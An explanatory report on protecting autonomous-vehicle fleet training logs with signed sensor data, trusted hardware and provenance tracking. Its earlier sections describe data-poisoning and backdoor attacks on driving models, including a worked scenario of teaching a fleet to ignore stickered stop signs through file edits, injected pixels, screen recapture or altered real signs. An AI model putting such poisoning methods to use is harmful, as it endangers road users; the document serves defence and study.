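# Signed sensor data, trusted hardware and provenance tracking for fleet training logs

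## What are fleet training logs, and where can false data enter them?

A training log is a stored recording of what a car or robot sensed, how it moved and what its human driver did, which a company keeps because it may train a model on it. Companies with many machines in the field use these logs for fleet learning, in which they train one shared model on recordings from the whole fleet and send the updated model back to every vehicle. A clip from one car, including a false one, can therefore change how all the others drive. Signed sensor data, trusted hardware and provenance tracking, which keeps a checkable record of where data came from and what happened to it afterwards, are meant to keep false clips out or at least make them traceable. These techniques tie a recording to the device that made it, but they don't establish whether the scene in front of the device was genuine, which is much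 harder to do.

Fleets collect large volumes of driving data. *Rivian buys Third Dimension AI to simulate real-world driving scenes* (Dina, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Rivian's pickups, SUVs and delivery vans share camera data with their owners' permission, and that the carmaker receives more than 400,000 driving sequences a day. At thirty seconds per sequence, reviewing one day's data would take more than 400 people a full shift. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an automated reviewer, the Waymo Critic, which examines the millions of road miles its vehicles drive each week. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of over 9 billion miles for Tesla. That number probably counts distance driven with the company's driver-assistance system switched on, since Tesla's *Customer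 Privacy Notice* rules out continuous recording and limits fleet-learning clips to 30 seconds.

### From the road to the model

A recording begins at the car's sensors, for example when the car approaches a junction and light from a stop sign reaches its front camera. Some fleets rely on cameras alone, and others add lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists eight to eleven outside cameras and no lidar for Tesla, and 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for Waymo. Someone can falsify the recording at this point without access to the car. They can build a staged scene, arranging real objects or people to mislead whoever uses the footage later. They can also use signal injection, aiming light, laser pulses or radio waves at a sensor so that it really measures something misleading.

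Gupta and Passerone's survey describes several attacks that use light to fool a car's sensors. One group of researchers reflected sunlight off a round mirror onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier labeled it as 80 km/h. Another group used LEDs to add stripes to a camera's image of a sign. People can't see these stripes, which appear because the camera reads its image row by row. Others used lasers to create fake obstacles in lidar data. These attacks were meant to fool a car immediately, but a car that is recording at the time also stores the resulting data.

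The camera turns light into pixel values and sends them over a cable to the vehicle's computer. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alhabib and Yadav, 2024) gives data rates of 20 to 40 megabytes a second for cameras and 10 to 70 for lidar. An attacker with physical access to the car can swap the camera for a doctored one, or tap the cable and insert their own pixels. This is digital injection, which means inserting or altering data after the sensor has produced it. It is harder for a stranger, who has to break into the car, than for the owner, who has regular access to it.

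Software on the computer then compresses the stream heavily. Thirty seconds at the camera rate above comes to between 600 and 1,200 megabytes, whereas Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* puts its video clips at several megabytes. Even if a clip held the view of only one camera out of eight, the file would be a small fraction of the raw data. The compressed video looks the same to a person, but its bits differ from the original, which complicates any scheme that vouches for exact data. Malware on the computer, or an owner who has gained control of it, can alter the stored video, change the accompanying record of speed, steering and braking, or quietly delete clips.

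Very little of what the sensors produce ever leaves the car. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, give the reason: ordinary driving fills most of any recording, rare and dangerous moments hardly appear in it, and keeping everything costs too much. So a trigger on the vehicle picks what to save. It can be

- a rule over raw signals, such as deceleration above a threshold;
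- a semantic match, where the onboard model recognises a particular kind of object;
- an error check, which fires when expected and observed behaviour diverge. In shadow mode, for instance, a driving model runs silently beside the human driver and the software saves moments where the two disagree.

Reis and colleagues also describe triggers that score each moment against the company's existing dataset to prioritize unusual scenes. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists emergency braking, sharp turns and close encounters as typical conditions for saving a clip.

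Such rules may help an attacker. A driver who brakes hard beside an altered sign can set off the trigger without changing any software, and a sign unlike anything in the existing dataset would get a high novelty score. Tesla requires the owner's agreement before it takes fleet-learning clips, but an attacker who owns the car can agree. Rivian's *What choices do I have regarding my vehicle cameras?* explains that owners can switch exterior-camera sharing on or off, and that the vehicle discards camera data from the first and last three minutes of drives associated with places the owner has saved. These privacy protections were not designed to keep out dishonest drivers.

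The chosen clip travels over a network to the data centre. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) lists interception in transit, alongside insiders, as a way to corrupt a dataset. Encrypting the connection stops most tampering by outsiders along the way, but a program can still pose as a car and send false clips if the server cannot tell the two apart. Privacy rules also make it harder for a training team to trace a suspicious clip to its source. Tesla promises that fleet-learning clips stay anonymous and are not linked to the owner or the vehicle, though it links clips of crashes to the vehicle identification number.

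In the data centre, software blurs faces and number plates before labelling begins. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the usual loop, known in the industry as a data flywheel. Models automatically label objects, lanes, traffic lights and signs, and people check the difficult scenes. Engineers retrain the driving model and send it out to vehicles, and its mistakes on the road come back for relabelling. An insider, or an outsider with an insider's password, can replace a file here or change the label "stop sign" to "billboard" without going near a vehicle. Stokes and colleagues wrote in 2021 that people copy training data widely and authenticate it weakly. They were describing machine learning datasets in general, and a carmaker's private store is presumably better guarded. Legitimate edits such as blurring also alter the data, and the record of origin has to survive them. Lineage systems are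 meant to preserve that record by linking raw recordings to the datasets, labels and models made from them.

The last step is training. Tesla's *Article 39* safety dashboard, published to support European approval, describes a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving, so the driver's actions in a clip are part of what the network learns. One clip may also be used many times. Rivian has bought software that rebuilds recorded footage as a 3D scene in which engineers can move the cameras, shift other road users and change the weather. A false sign in the footage would presumably appear in every variation.

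### What an attacker gains

Data poisoning means placing false or misleading examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The *data poisoning* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, requires only that an adversary control part of the data. The most attractive goal for an attacker is a backdoor, which lets the model drive normally until it meets a trigger that the attacker chose, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. *BadDreamer* (2026) targets a model that predicts the next frames of a driving video. The researchers added a rider coming towards the car to four frames and left the next four untouched, which taught the model that such a rider vanishes and the road ahead is clear. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses a set pattern of movement by other vehicles as the trigger,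 which an attacker could perform on a real road. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) uses generated objects that blend into the scene. In all three, the researchers put the poisoned examples into the training set themselves, so the results show how models respond to bad data but not how hard it is to get such data past a carmaker.

### Four ways to make a fleet ignore a road sign

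Suppose an attacker wants a fleet to learn to ignore a certain road sign, say any stop sign with a small yellow sticker on it. Once the model has learned this, a sticker is enough to disable a stop sign anywhere. To get there, the attacker needs training logs in which cars drive past such signs without stopping, or in which the labels call the signs something else. There are four ways to try:

- (a) Editing files. The attacker takes genuine clips and paints stickers onto the stop signs, then removes the driver's braking from the accompanying record. This works on the vehicle's computer, on the upload path or in the data centre, wherever the attacker has access.
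- (b) Feeding false pixels into the cable. A small computer takes the camera's place and plays synthetic video of stickered signs. The vehicle's own software then compresses and uploads it like any other footage.
- (c) Filming a screen. The attacker leaves the car's electronics alone and puts a display in front of the lens, so that the real camera records a picture of a picture. This is recapture.
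- (d) Putting up real altered signs and driving past them. Nobody edits anything, and the car has no fault.

The cases are ordered by where the deception happens, from the stored file in (a) to the street in (d). A check that starts at the sensor can in principle catch (a) and (b), because the data differ from what the sensor measured. In (c) and (d), a real camera recorded real light at the stated time, so the data match what the sensor measured and every later check on the file would pass.

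The attacker's effort follows roughly the opposite order. An insider with the right permissions could edit thousands of files with a script, while someone altering signs would need a ladder, a car and hours of driving to produce a handful of clips. Attack (d) might also fail, because a company that trains only on good driving may throw out clips in which somebody runs a stop sign. The attacker would have to find places where driving on looks reasonable, or hope that the automatic labeller misreads the sign.

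### The cryptographic tools

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if any bit of the data changes. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" is a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The hash of a whole video is also 64 characters long. Computing a hash requires no secret, so an attacker who edits a clip can compute a new hash to match. The original hash helps only if it is stored where the attacker cannot change it.

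A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key. Suppose the camera and the vehicle's computer share the key. The camera uses it to calculate a short check value from a frame, then sends the value with the frame. The computer repeats the calculation and compares the results. Someone with access to the cable but not the key can alter the frame but cannot produce the matching check value.

Suppose the computer forwards the frame and its MAC to a remote training team. The team needs the key to check the MAC. If the carmaker shares the key, a match proves only that some key holder made the MAC, and the camera, the computer and the team all hold the key. Malware that controls the computer could invent a frame and compute a valid MAC for it. IEEE's *non repudiation* page explains that the recipient holds the same key as the sender and so could have forged the message. NIST accordingly says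 that MACs provide authenticity and integrity but not non-repudiation, the property that a signer cannot later deny having signed.

To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but can't use that key to sign. A toy version of RSA, one of the older signature schemes, shows how this works. Let the public key be the pair (33, 3) and the private key 7, and let the hash of a clip be 4. To sign, the camera computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. To verify, the training team computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the hash. An edited clip would almost certainly have a different hash, so the numbers would not match. Anyone can work out the private key in this example by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of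 digits long. With a real key, the team, a regulator or a court can check the camera's signature but could not have forged it. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, users can verify that the private key belonging to a given public key signed the message. This does not establish that the clip accurately shows what happened on the street.

Anyone can generate a public key, including an attacker, so the key alone doesn't show who owns it. A certificate ties the key to its owner. According to *Message Authentication*, an entry from the US research non-profit MITRE, a certification authority verifies who owns the key, then signs the identity and the public key together. In a fleet, the carmaker's authority might sign the statement "this public key belongs to front camera 4711". The training team can then check the certificates of a million cameras with only the authority's public key.

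Attestation is signed evidence of a device's hardware identity and the software it is running. A server sends the car's computer a random number. A chip in the computer returns a signed message containing the number, the identity of the hardware and a hash of the running software. The server compares that hash with the hash of the official release and can refuse uploads if the two differ. The random number prevents a compromised computer from replaying a message signed before it was compromised. Attestation is only as reliable as the chip and the key inside it, which are the root of trust for every other check on the device.

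## How does a camera or lidar prove to the vehicle's computer that its data is genuine?

An attacker could teach a fleet to ignore stop signs by attaching a small device to a car's camera cable and feeding the car false pixels. Researchers at Ritsumeikan University in Japan tested a version of this attack in *Hash-Based Message Authentication Code with a Reverse Fuzzy Extractor* (2025). They injected electrical faults into the link between an image sensor and its host computer when a stop sign came into view, and a sign classifier labelled all 50 altered images as a 60 km/h limit. They suggest that a car-sharing customer could plant such a device.

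The sensor can expose such tampering by attaching a MAC to its data for the computer to check. Chipmakers first used their own designs for this. *Understanding the Need for Cyber-Secure Image Sensors in ADAS* (Rota, 2023) dates the first such features at the chipmaker onsemi to 2018. The MIPI Alliance is the industry body that develops CSI-2, the usual interface for automotive image sensors. In October 2024 it released a common design called the Camera Security Framework. The announcement (MIPI Alliance, 2024) lists Bosch, Mobileye, NVIDIA, Sony and onsemi among the participants.

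The framework has four specifications. Camera Security covers identities and keys, and Camera Security Profiles defines common combinations of options so that products from different makers work together. Camera Service Extensions (CSE) 2.0 protects the images. The fourth, CCISE, protects the commands that configure the sensor and came out only in December 2025, according to MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*. Only members can read the specifications, so outsiders have to judge the design from the alliance's summaries and the public standard it builds on.

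### Identity and keys at start-up

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a public standard from the standards body DMTF. Under DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, the manufacturer gives each device its own key pair at the factory, and usually a certificate for the public key. The certificates form a chain. For example, a root authority signs a camera factory's certificate, and the factory signs each camera's certificate. The vehicle's computer needs to store only the root certificate.

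When the car starts, the exchange runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer and the camera agree on a protocol version and a set of algorithms.
2. The computer fetches the camera's certificate chain and checks each signature back to the root.
3. The computer sends a random number, and the camera signs it with its private key. A counterfeit camera can copy a genuine certificate, which is public, but it can't produce this signature.
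4. The computer can ask for attestation of the camera's firmware and configuration, which SPDM calls measurements.
5. The two sides agree on session keys, which they will use for the MACs.

The camera and the vehicle's computer can agree on a secret key even if somebody is tapping the cable between them. In the Diffie–Hellman method, one of several ways to do this, both sides start from public numbers, say 5 and 23. The camera picks a secret 6 and sends the remainder of 5⁶ divided by 23, which is 8. The computer picks a secret 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵ divided by 23, which is 19. The camera then divides 19⁶ by 23, the computer divides 8¹⁵ by 23, and both get the remainder 2, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees only 8 and 19 being sent. Real systems use far larger numbers or elliptic curves. The camera also signs its part of the exchange, since otherwise an attacker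 in the middle could agree on one key with the camera and another with the computer.

SPDM also allows mutual authentication, in which the computer must prove its identity to the camera. Earlier designs often left this out. *Cyber Security for CMOS Image Sensors* (Fowler, Chen and Johnson, 2023), a workshop paper from the sensor maker OmniVision, describes a typical system in which only the sensor presents a certificate, so the sensor will stream to any receiver that can negotiate a connection. This one-way check is enough to expose a fake camera, but mutual authentication also lets a genuine camera refuse a computer it doesn't recognize, which matters for privacy and for control of the camera's settings.

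Authentication takes time, and drivers expect cameras to work as soon as the car starts. In *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023) measured a start-up delay of tens of milliseconds, though on virtual devices rather than camera chips. The MIPI Alliance planned a "fast boot" option for 2026 that halves the number of handshake operations.

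### Frames and commands while driving

Once the session is running, the camera uses CSE 2.0 to add MACs to its stream. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* describes two formats. One adds a header and footer to each packet and can carry a MAC for each message, each type of data or each frame. The simpler one adds up to three extra packets to a frame and works only frame by frame. In either format, the MACs let the computer detect a change made to any protected pixel as it travels over the cable.

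MIPI Alliance's *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework* recommends two sets of algorithms: AES-CMAC for simple sensors, typically below 2 gigabits a second, and AES-GMAC for faster ones with dedicated circuits. Only the second set offers encryption, which is optional. Encryption keeps someone who taps the cable from seeing the pictures, but it can't replace the MAC, because in AES-CTR, the mode MIPI chose, flipping a bit of the encrypted stream flips the same bit of the decrypted picture. An attacker could therefore damage an image without being able to read it.

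An attacker might also replay old frames without altering them. In Rota's example, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds the processor a loop of clear road. Frames from an earlier session fail the check because the session key has changed. Within a session, each frame needs a number that never repeats. In Fowler and colleagues' design, the sensor generates this number for every image and includes it in the MAC calculation. The computer must also remember enough to reject any number it has already accepted.

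The MAC travels unchanged from the sensor chip to the processor chip, even through the bridges and aggregators that often connect cameras in cars. MACsec, a common way of protecting Ethernet links, secures each hop separately, so a tampered bridge could alter the picture between hops. With MIPI's scheme, a bridge can drop frames but cannot alter protected data unnoticed. Hawkes and Wietfeldt (2024), in *Camera Security Framework Addresses Regulatory Requirements*, recommend authenticating the bridges as well.

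A check can fail because of a transmission error as well as an attack. Fowler and colleagues calculate that an automotive sensor can send 10¹³ bits an hour, and that a link with one error per 10¹² bits would corrupt several frames in that time. A MAC check fails in the same way for a stray bit as for a forged stop sign. They propose an error-correcting code that adds two bytes to every 16, which would raise the expected time between uncorrected errors to more than 70,000 years but require some extra chip area and power. The carmaker decides how the vehicle responds to a failed check, and onsemi (2023) leaves that decision to the vehicle's processor. A cautious carmaker might have the vehicle keep driving on its other sensors and exclude the suspect frames from training.

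The commands sent to the camera also need protection. Someone who raises the exposure until a white-on-red sign washes out has falsified the recording without editing any pixels, and the camera will still attach a valid MAC to it. CCISE adds MACs and optional encryption to this control channel. The overhead is large for such short messages. Fowler and colleagues put the minimum at about 48 bytes for a command that normally takes a few, because the random number, the encrypted command and the MAC take 16 bytes each.

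Even a MAC computed by the sensor's chip does not protect every wire. A threat analysis by the Japanese research institute AIST, which GlobalPlatform (2025) published, includes the sensor's clock, reset and power lines in the attack surface. An attacker who disturbs those lines may change what the chip does before it computes a MAC.

### Why sensors don't sign every line

A signature would be more useful to a distant training team than a MAC, but the usual objection is speed. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for checking the decisions of self-driving cars, includes timings for authenticating 100 lidar points one by one:

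| Method | Create 100 check values | Create and verify 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hash with a shared secret | 0.6 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Ed25519 signature | 5.6 ms | 18.1 ms |
| RSA signature | 501.8 ms | 506.1 ms |

For a camera that sends 1,080 lines 30 times a second, signing every line with Ed25519, a modern signature scheme, would take about 1.8 seconds of computing per second of video at the speeds measured for lidar points. RSA would take more than two and a half minutes, and the shared-secret method about a fifth of a second. These figures are rough, since a line of video is longer than a lidar point and the timings were not measured on a sensor chip.

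One Ed25519 signature per frame, however, would take under two milliseconds per second of video, plus the time to hash the pixels. Speed is therefore a clearer reason to avoid signing each line than to avoid signing each frame. The better explanation for using MACs is that only the vehicle's computer needs to verify the data sent over the link. It already shares a key with the camera, and a MAC needs less circuitry than a signature on a chip with little spare room.

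### All the pixels or only some

Even MACs add overhead at several gigabits a second. Hawkes and Wietfeldt (2025), in *New Camera Security Framework Addresses Security Requirements*, cite bandwidth, power and heat as reasons to let designers protect only part of a frame. The framework's settings range from full integrity protection with encryption to no protection, and a camera can change the setting from one frame to the next. A carmaker could therefore truthfully advertise that its cameras support the framework while leaving most pixels unprotected.

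Fowler and colleagues argue that a MAC covering only some of an image's pixels gives very weak protection, even if the sensor uses its secret key to choose those pixels at random. They consider an attacker who obtains an image with a valid MAC, changes one pixel and submits the altered image with the old MAC. If the MAC covers *x* of the *y* pixels, the forgery passes with probability 1 − *x*/*y*, which is the chance that the changed pixel is not covered. With half the pixels covered, the attacker succeeds half the time. If the MAC leaves out just one pixel from an image of 2²⁷ pixels (about 134 million), the attacker still has a 2⁻²⁷ chance of success, and cryptographers usually want less than 2⁻⁹⁰.

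This is the right standard for a MAC, but it is stricter than training data may need. Changing a single pixel will rarely affect what a model learns, and adding a sticker to a stop sign in an image means changing hundreds. If each pixel has an independent 50% chance of being protected, an attacker who changes 100 pixels goes undetected with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Protecting randomly chosen whole lines is weaker. If the sensor protects a random tenth of its lines and the sticker spans 20 lines, the edit goes undetected in about 12% of frames. If the sticker has to appear in ten consecutive frames, the chance that all ten edits go undetected falls below one in a billion, provided the sensor chooses new lines for each frame.

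A fixed choice of which pixels to authenticate is much worse, because anyone who learns which parts of the frame a car leaves out can edit them freely. MIPI's partial modes let designers select data by how critical it is. For training, full coverage is the safe choice, and a log from a car with partial coverage should include a record of which pixels the MACs covered.

### Keys from manufacturing variations

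The handshake assumes that a sensor can store a private key. Oyama, Hagizaki and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of an Image Tampering Detection System*, point out that image sensors often have no permanent memory, and that loading secret keys safely in the factory adds cost. Their alternative is a physical unclonable function (PUF), which derives a key from the small manufacturing differences between chips of the same design. The transistors in an image sensor's pixels switch at slightly different voltages. The camera normally subtracts these differences from the picture, but in PUF mode it reads them out, compares neighbouring pixels and records a 1 or a 0 for each pair.

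Electrical noise changes the resulting string slightly between readings, but a MAC key must be exact. The Ritsumeikan group handles this with error correction. As a toy example, suppose the computer stored the response 100 when the factory registered the camera, and today the camera reads 101. The camera picks a random bit, 1, and repeats it as 111. It combines 111 with 101, writing a 1 wherever the two differ, and sends the result, 010. The computer combines 010 with its stored 100 and gets 110. Two of the three bits are 1, so it corrects this to 111, combines that with 010 and recovers 101. Both sides can now hash today's reading into a key, and the camera never had to send the reading over the cable.

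*Hash-Based Message Authentication Code with a Reverse Fuzzy Extractor* reports tests on 15 two-megapixel sensors. At the worst combination of voltage and temperature, 1.62% of the bits changed. In 620,000 simulated attempts using the measured responses, key recovery failed 476 times with a light error-correcting code and never with a stronger one. These are good results for a small sample, but the tests covered only 0 to 60 °C, while AEC-Q100 Grade 2, a common standard for automotive chips, covers −40 to 105 °C. The paper leaves harsh conditions to future work. It also tested the on-chip MAC circuit only in simulation and on a separate programmable chip.

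Oyama and colleagues showed that a sensor's limited memory can accommodate the calculation of a message authentication code (MAC). They fed pixels into the hash as the sensor read them out, which cut the extra memory needed from 3 megabits to 576 bits. The host verified the MACs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor isolated from the main operating system, and the check failed when the researchers altered the image.

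Other PUF designs have had problems. A paper announced by IACR (2022), the cryptographers' research association, showed that simple sorting attacks could predict the responses of an image-sensor protocol from 2014. Using each challenge only once helps, but the supply of challenges is limited. *Area-Efficient Post-Processing Circuits for Physically Unclonable Function with 2-Mpixel CMOS Image Sensor* gives 4,050 authentications with basic processing and 14,858 with a more elaborate method. A car that authenticates its camera four times a day would use up the smaller number in under three years. Gao, Shen and Ren, in *Sensor-based Vehicle Image Authentication*, object that an earlier design needed a mechanical shutter to keep out light. They propose measuring how fast each pixel's charge drains away, which they tested in device simulations and on an existing image set. PUFs for vehicle cameras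 are promising, but the public tests cover far less than a decade of road use.

### Lidar and radar

MIPI counts lidars and radars as image sensors, so those that use CSI-2 can use the same protection. *Securing Camera Data* (Neustadter and Kalra, 2026) describes a CSE 2.0 circuit design from Synopsys that chipmakers can build into their processors, and lists radars and lidars among the sensors it can connect. Many lidars send their points over Ethernet instead, where MACsec can protect each hop. The timings in *Certified Control* suggest that shared-secret authentication is fast enough in principle, but the project's prototype did not include it. *A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments* (2025) mentions another research idea, embedding a cryptographic watermark in the point cloud so that later tampering can be detected.

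It is harder to say whether lidars and radars on the road authenticate their data. Neustadter and Kalra describe a circuit design for sale, which shows that authentication is possible, but they name no lidar, radar or car that uses it. Cameras are better documented. Rota states that onsemi's image sensors already provide certificates and MACs, and Telematics Wire reports that Sony's IMX828 supports tamper detection and secure communications as an option. Buyers and researchers can't tell from a data sheet whether a given carmaker switches these features on.

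Protecting the link also doesn't help if the sensor itself is compromised. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) worked with a lidar vendor to put test malware inside a real sensor, where it added false objects and removed real ones before the point cloud left the device. A MAC computed after that step would still be valid. They warn that sensors may lack secure boot, which blocks unapproved firmware, and that attestation is not yet standard on sensors. SPDM's firmware measurements would help against malware installed later, but not against malware that a supplier had slipped into the official firmware, because the hash would match the approved one.

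### Replacing a broken camera

If the vehicle's computer accepts any camera with a certificate from a trusted manufacturer, a replacement fitted by a garage can work straight away. So can a genuine camera taken from a scrapped car, even if somebody has tampered with it. A carmaker can prevent this by pairing the computer with individual cameras, for example through a pre-shared key or a stored list of public keys, but the garage then needs a way to register the replacement. PUF designs always need this registration step, because the computer must store the new sensor's response before it can authenticate the sensor.

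Pairing therefore gives the carmaker control over who can repair the car. If only its own dealers can register parts, independent garages lose work and owners may pay more. But if any garage can register them, an attacker may be able to borrow or steal the registration tool and register a fake camera as genuine. A compromise would be to let any garage register a part that has a valid certificate, and to record each replacement so that the training team can look more closely at recordings made just after it.

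### What stays inside the vehicle

If a MAC covers the whole frame and every check passes, the computer has verified that the pixels came from a device holding a certified key and that nobody altered or replayed them on the way. Attestation also shows which firmware the device reported. These checks can't establish whether the camera was facing a real street or a screen.

The training team cannot verify the sensor data as well as the vehicle's computer can. The message authentication codes (MACs) do not survive compression, and even with the raw frames and the session key, they would not prove to an outsider that the frames came from the camera. The only evidence that reaches the data centre is the computer's report that the checks passed, which malware on the computer could forge.

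## How can a distant training team check which sensor made a recording, and when and where?

After checking the camera's MACs, the vehicle's computer turns the raw frames into finished pictures and compresses them. If it then signs the compressed file, the training team can detect tampering during upload or in storage, but not tampering inside the car before the file was signed.

Exploiting this gap can be cheap. Jang (2025) points out in *Signing Right Away* that shops openly sell adapters that convert HDMI, a laptop's usual video output, into CSI-2, the signal that cameras send. An attacker can connect one in place of the camera and play a synthetic video. If the device doesn't authenticate its camera, its software will put a valid signature on footage that no camera recorded. MIPI's link MACs block the adapter, but malware on the computer can still replace frames after the MAC check, so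 the frames have to be signed somewhere the malware can't reach.

### Signing on the main processor

Many processors already contain a TEE, so signing there needs the least new hardware. *Vronicle* (Liu, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2021) describes two versions of a phone camera based on this approach. In one, the whole camera app runs inside the TEE. Phones of the time didn't allow this, so the prototype used the other version, an ordinary Android app backed by Google's SafetyNet service, which checks the phone's hardware, operating system and app and returns a signed report. The phone must supply two reports, so that it can't pass the check and then change its software before recording. An attacker who takes over the core of the operating system could still defeat this version. Vronicle's delay would matter little for training data. Uploading a ten-second 720p clip and applying six filters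 in protected cloud programs took about 44 seconds, compared with an average of 31 seconds to upload the same clip to YouTube.

Jang's design connects the TEE to an authenticated camera link much like MIPI's. The TEE checks the MAC on each frame, converts the raw pixels into a finished image in isolated memory and signs the result, so in principle the main operating system never handles an unsigned picture. One practical difficulty is that the encrypted stream reaches the TEE through the image signal processor (ISP), the dedicated circuit that normally turns raw pixels into a picture, and the ISP can't do that work on encrypted pixels. Either the TEE has to do it in software, a heavy load with eight cameras, or the chipmaker has to bring the ISP inside the protected area.

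Attackers have broken into TEEs before. In *ProvCam*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) assume that the person trying to fake a video owns the camera, which also suits a fleet of privately owned cars. They estimate that a TEE able to record video contains at least 680,000 lines of code, because it needs its own operating system and drivers for the sensor, ISP and video encoder. Frames also travel between the processor and separate memory chips over wires that a determined owner could tap.

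### Signing in the camera

A camera that compresses its own video can sign the file that the training team will receive. Some security cameras already do this. Axis, a maker of network cameras, launched an open-source project for signed video in 2021, and the industry body ONVIF has standardised the same approach.

A video encoder stores frames in groups, each with one complete picture followed by a second or two of frames stored mainly as changes from it. Under ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026), the camera hashes the complete picture *I* to get *h* = H(*I*). For each later frame *F* in the group, it calculates H(*h*, H(*F*)), which ties the frame to the picture it depends on. It lists these hashes, adds the hash of the previous group's complete picture and signs the list. The camera puts the list and signature in a part of the video stream that ordinary players ignore. The list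 no longer matches the video if someone alters or removes a frame, and reordering the groups breaks the links between them.

Signing video uses little extra bandwidth. Axis reports that one signature per second adds 27 kilobits a second to video at 30 frames a second. For each camera, that adds about 100 kilobytes to a 30-second clip of several megabytes.

A fleet would have to handle some awkward details:

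- Anyone can strip out the signatures and leave an ordinary unsigned video, so the training team must reject unsigned clips.
- A clip that ends between two signatures has a tail that nobody can verify. The car would need to cut clips at group boundaries and keep the signature that follows.
- ONVIF leaves some header data out of the hashes, although it acknowledges that this data can affect how the video looks.
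- The signature covers what happens after the video leaves the camera, so faulty or malicious firmware inside the camera can alter the picture first.

Axis also ships the feature switched off. The larger obstacle for carmakers is that automotive cameras usually send raw pixels to a central computer, and the ONVIF standard does not cover raw video.

ProvCam deals with the firmware problem by putting a sensor, image signal processor, encoder and signing circuit in one sealed package with very little software. When a trusted recording starts, the module resets itself and ignores commands from the main processor until the recording ends. It then signs a hash that depends on every compressed frame. Someone who controls the rest of the device can stop the recording or delete it, but can't change it without invalidating the signature.

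Memory was the main difficulty, because a high-resolution frame can reach 10 megabytes and storing it inside the module would take a lot of circuitry. Liu and colleagues had the module store frames in the device's ordinary memory instead, even though an attacker might control it. The module hashes each frame as it goes out to memory and again as it comes back, and does not sign the video if the hashes differ. At first the hashes differed even for untouched frames, because the ISP writes pixels row by row while the encoder reads them in blocks. A small buffer that restores the original order solved this and cut the extra hardware at 720p from about 182 million transistors to 54 million, which is roughly 0.3% of the number in a recent phone processor.

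The prototype recorded 720p video at 60 frames a second with almost no loss of speed. A normal recording pipeline drew 5.27 watts and the prototype drew 0.587 watts more, so eight modules would add just under 5 watts. Liu and colleagues built it on a programmable chip and expect a dedicated chip to do better.

ProvCam would still need changes before a fleet could use it. Its final hash chains all the frames, so a verifier needs the complete recording, but a car uploads only 30 seconds of a much longer drive. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing the chain with a hash tree, which would let a verifier check one segment without the rest. The trusted mode also supports only one fixed configuration, which prevents an attacker from spoiling the exposure but also keeps the car from adjusting the camera as it enters a tunnel.

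### Apple Reference Image

In September 2026 Apple released the first mass-market camera sensor that signs its own pixels. The sensor is in the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and it signs pixels in an optional mode for still photographs called Apple Reference Image. The sensor signs the raw data, and attested software later turns that data into a picture. Apple (2026) explains that it rejected two simpler designs because a signature on the raw pixels alone doesn't produce a viewable picture, and a signature at the end of processing would also cover pixels that an attacker had injected or a compromised operating system had altered.

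Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, and Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, describe parts of the process in more detail. It runs as follows:

1. In the factory, the sensor generates its own key pair for ECDSA P-256, a widely used signature scheme, and never releases the private key. Apple certifies the public key. The phone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, has its own key, and Apple signs a device manifest that links the two.
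2. When the photographer uses the mode, the sensor goes through a secure boot into a special capture mode. It signs the pixels immediately after capture, and its firmware can't alter them.
3. The Secure Enclave signs the few facts that come from outside the sensor, such as focal length and digital zoom, together with a hash of the sensor's signature. This ties those facts to one photograph.
4. The phone stores the pixels, signatures and timestamps as a "digital negative". The owner can keep it undeveloped for as long as they like.
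5. To develop it, the phone uploads the entire negative to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of attested servers. The software there verifies the signatures and timestamps and confirms that the sensor and Secure Enclave belong to the same phone. A neural network also scores whether the pixels have the physical properties of real sensor data.
6. The servers convert the raw pixels into a JPEG, and Apple's signing service signs it twice, once with RSA and once with ML-DSA, a newer scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

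The neural network in step 5 is a second defence. Someone who extracted a sensor's private key could sign any pixels, but would still have to make them look like raw data from that kind of sensor. If a forgery gets through, Apple can revoke one photograph or every photograph from a given sensor.

Compared with the other designs, this one requires trusting very little on the phone. Malware can delete a negative, but it can't change the pixels without invalidating the sensor's signature. The photographer has to trust Apple much more, though, because Apple certifies the sensors, approves the cloud software and issues the final signature. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this when the design came out and also pointed out that someone could photograph a screen.

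### From photographs to driving video

Apple Reference Image handles one photograph at a time from one camera. A car with eight cameras, each recording 30 frames a second, produces 240 frames a second. Signing them all is probably manageable, since each sensor would make only 30 signatures a second, but uploading them all for development is not. At the data rates in the first section, 30 seconds of raw video takes 600 to 1,200 megabytes per camera. If Rivian's 400,000 daily sequences each held that much raw video from one camera, the fleet would send 240 to 480 terabytes a day.

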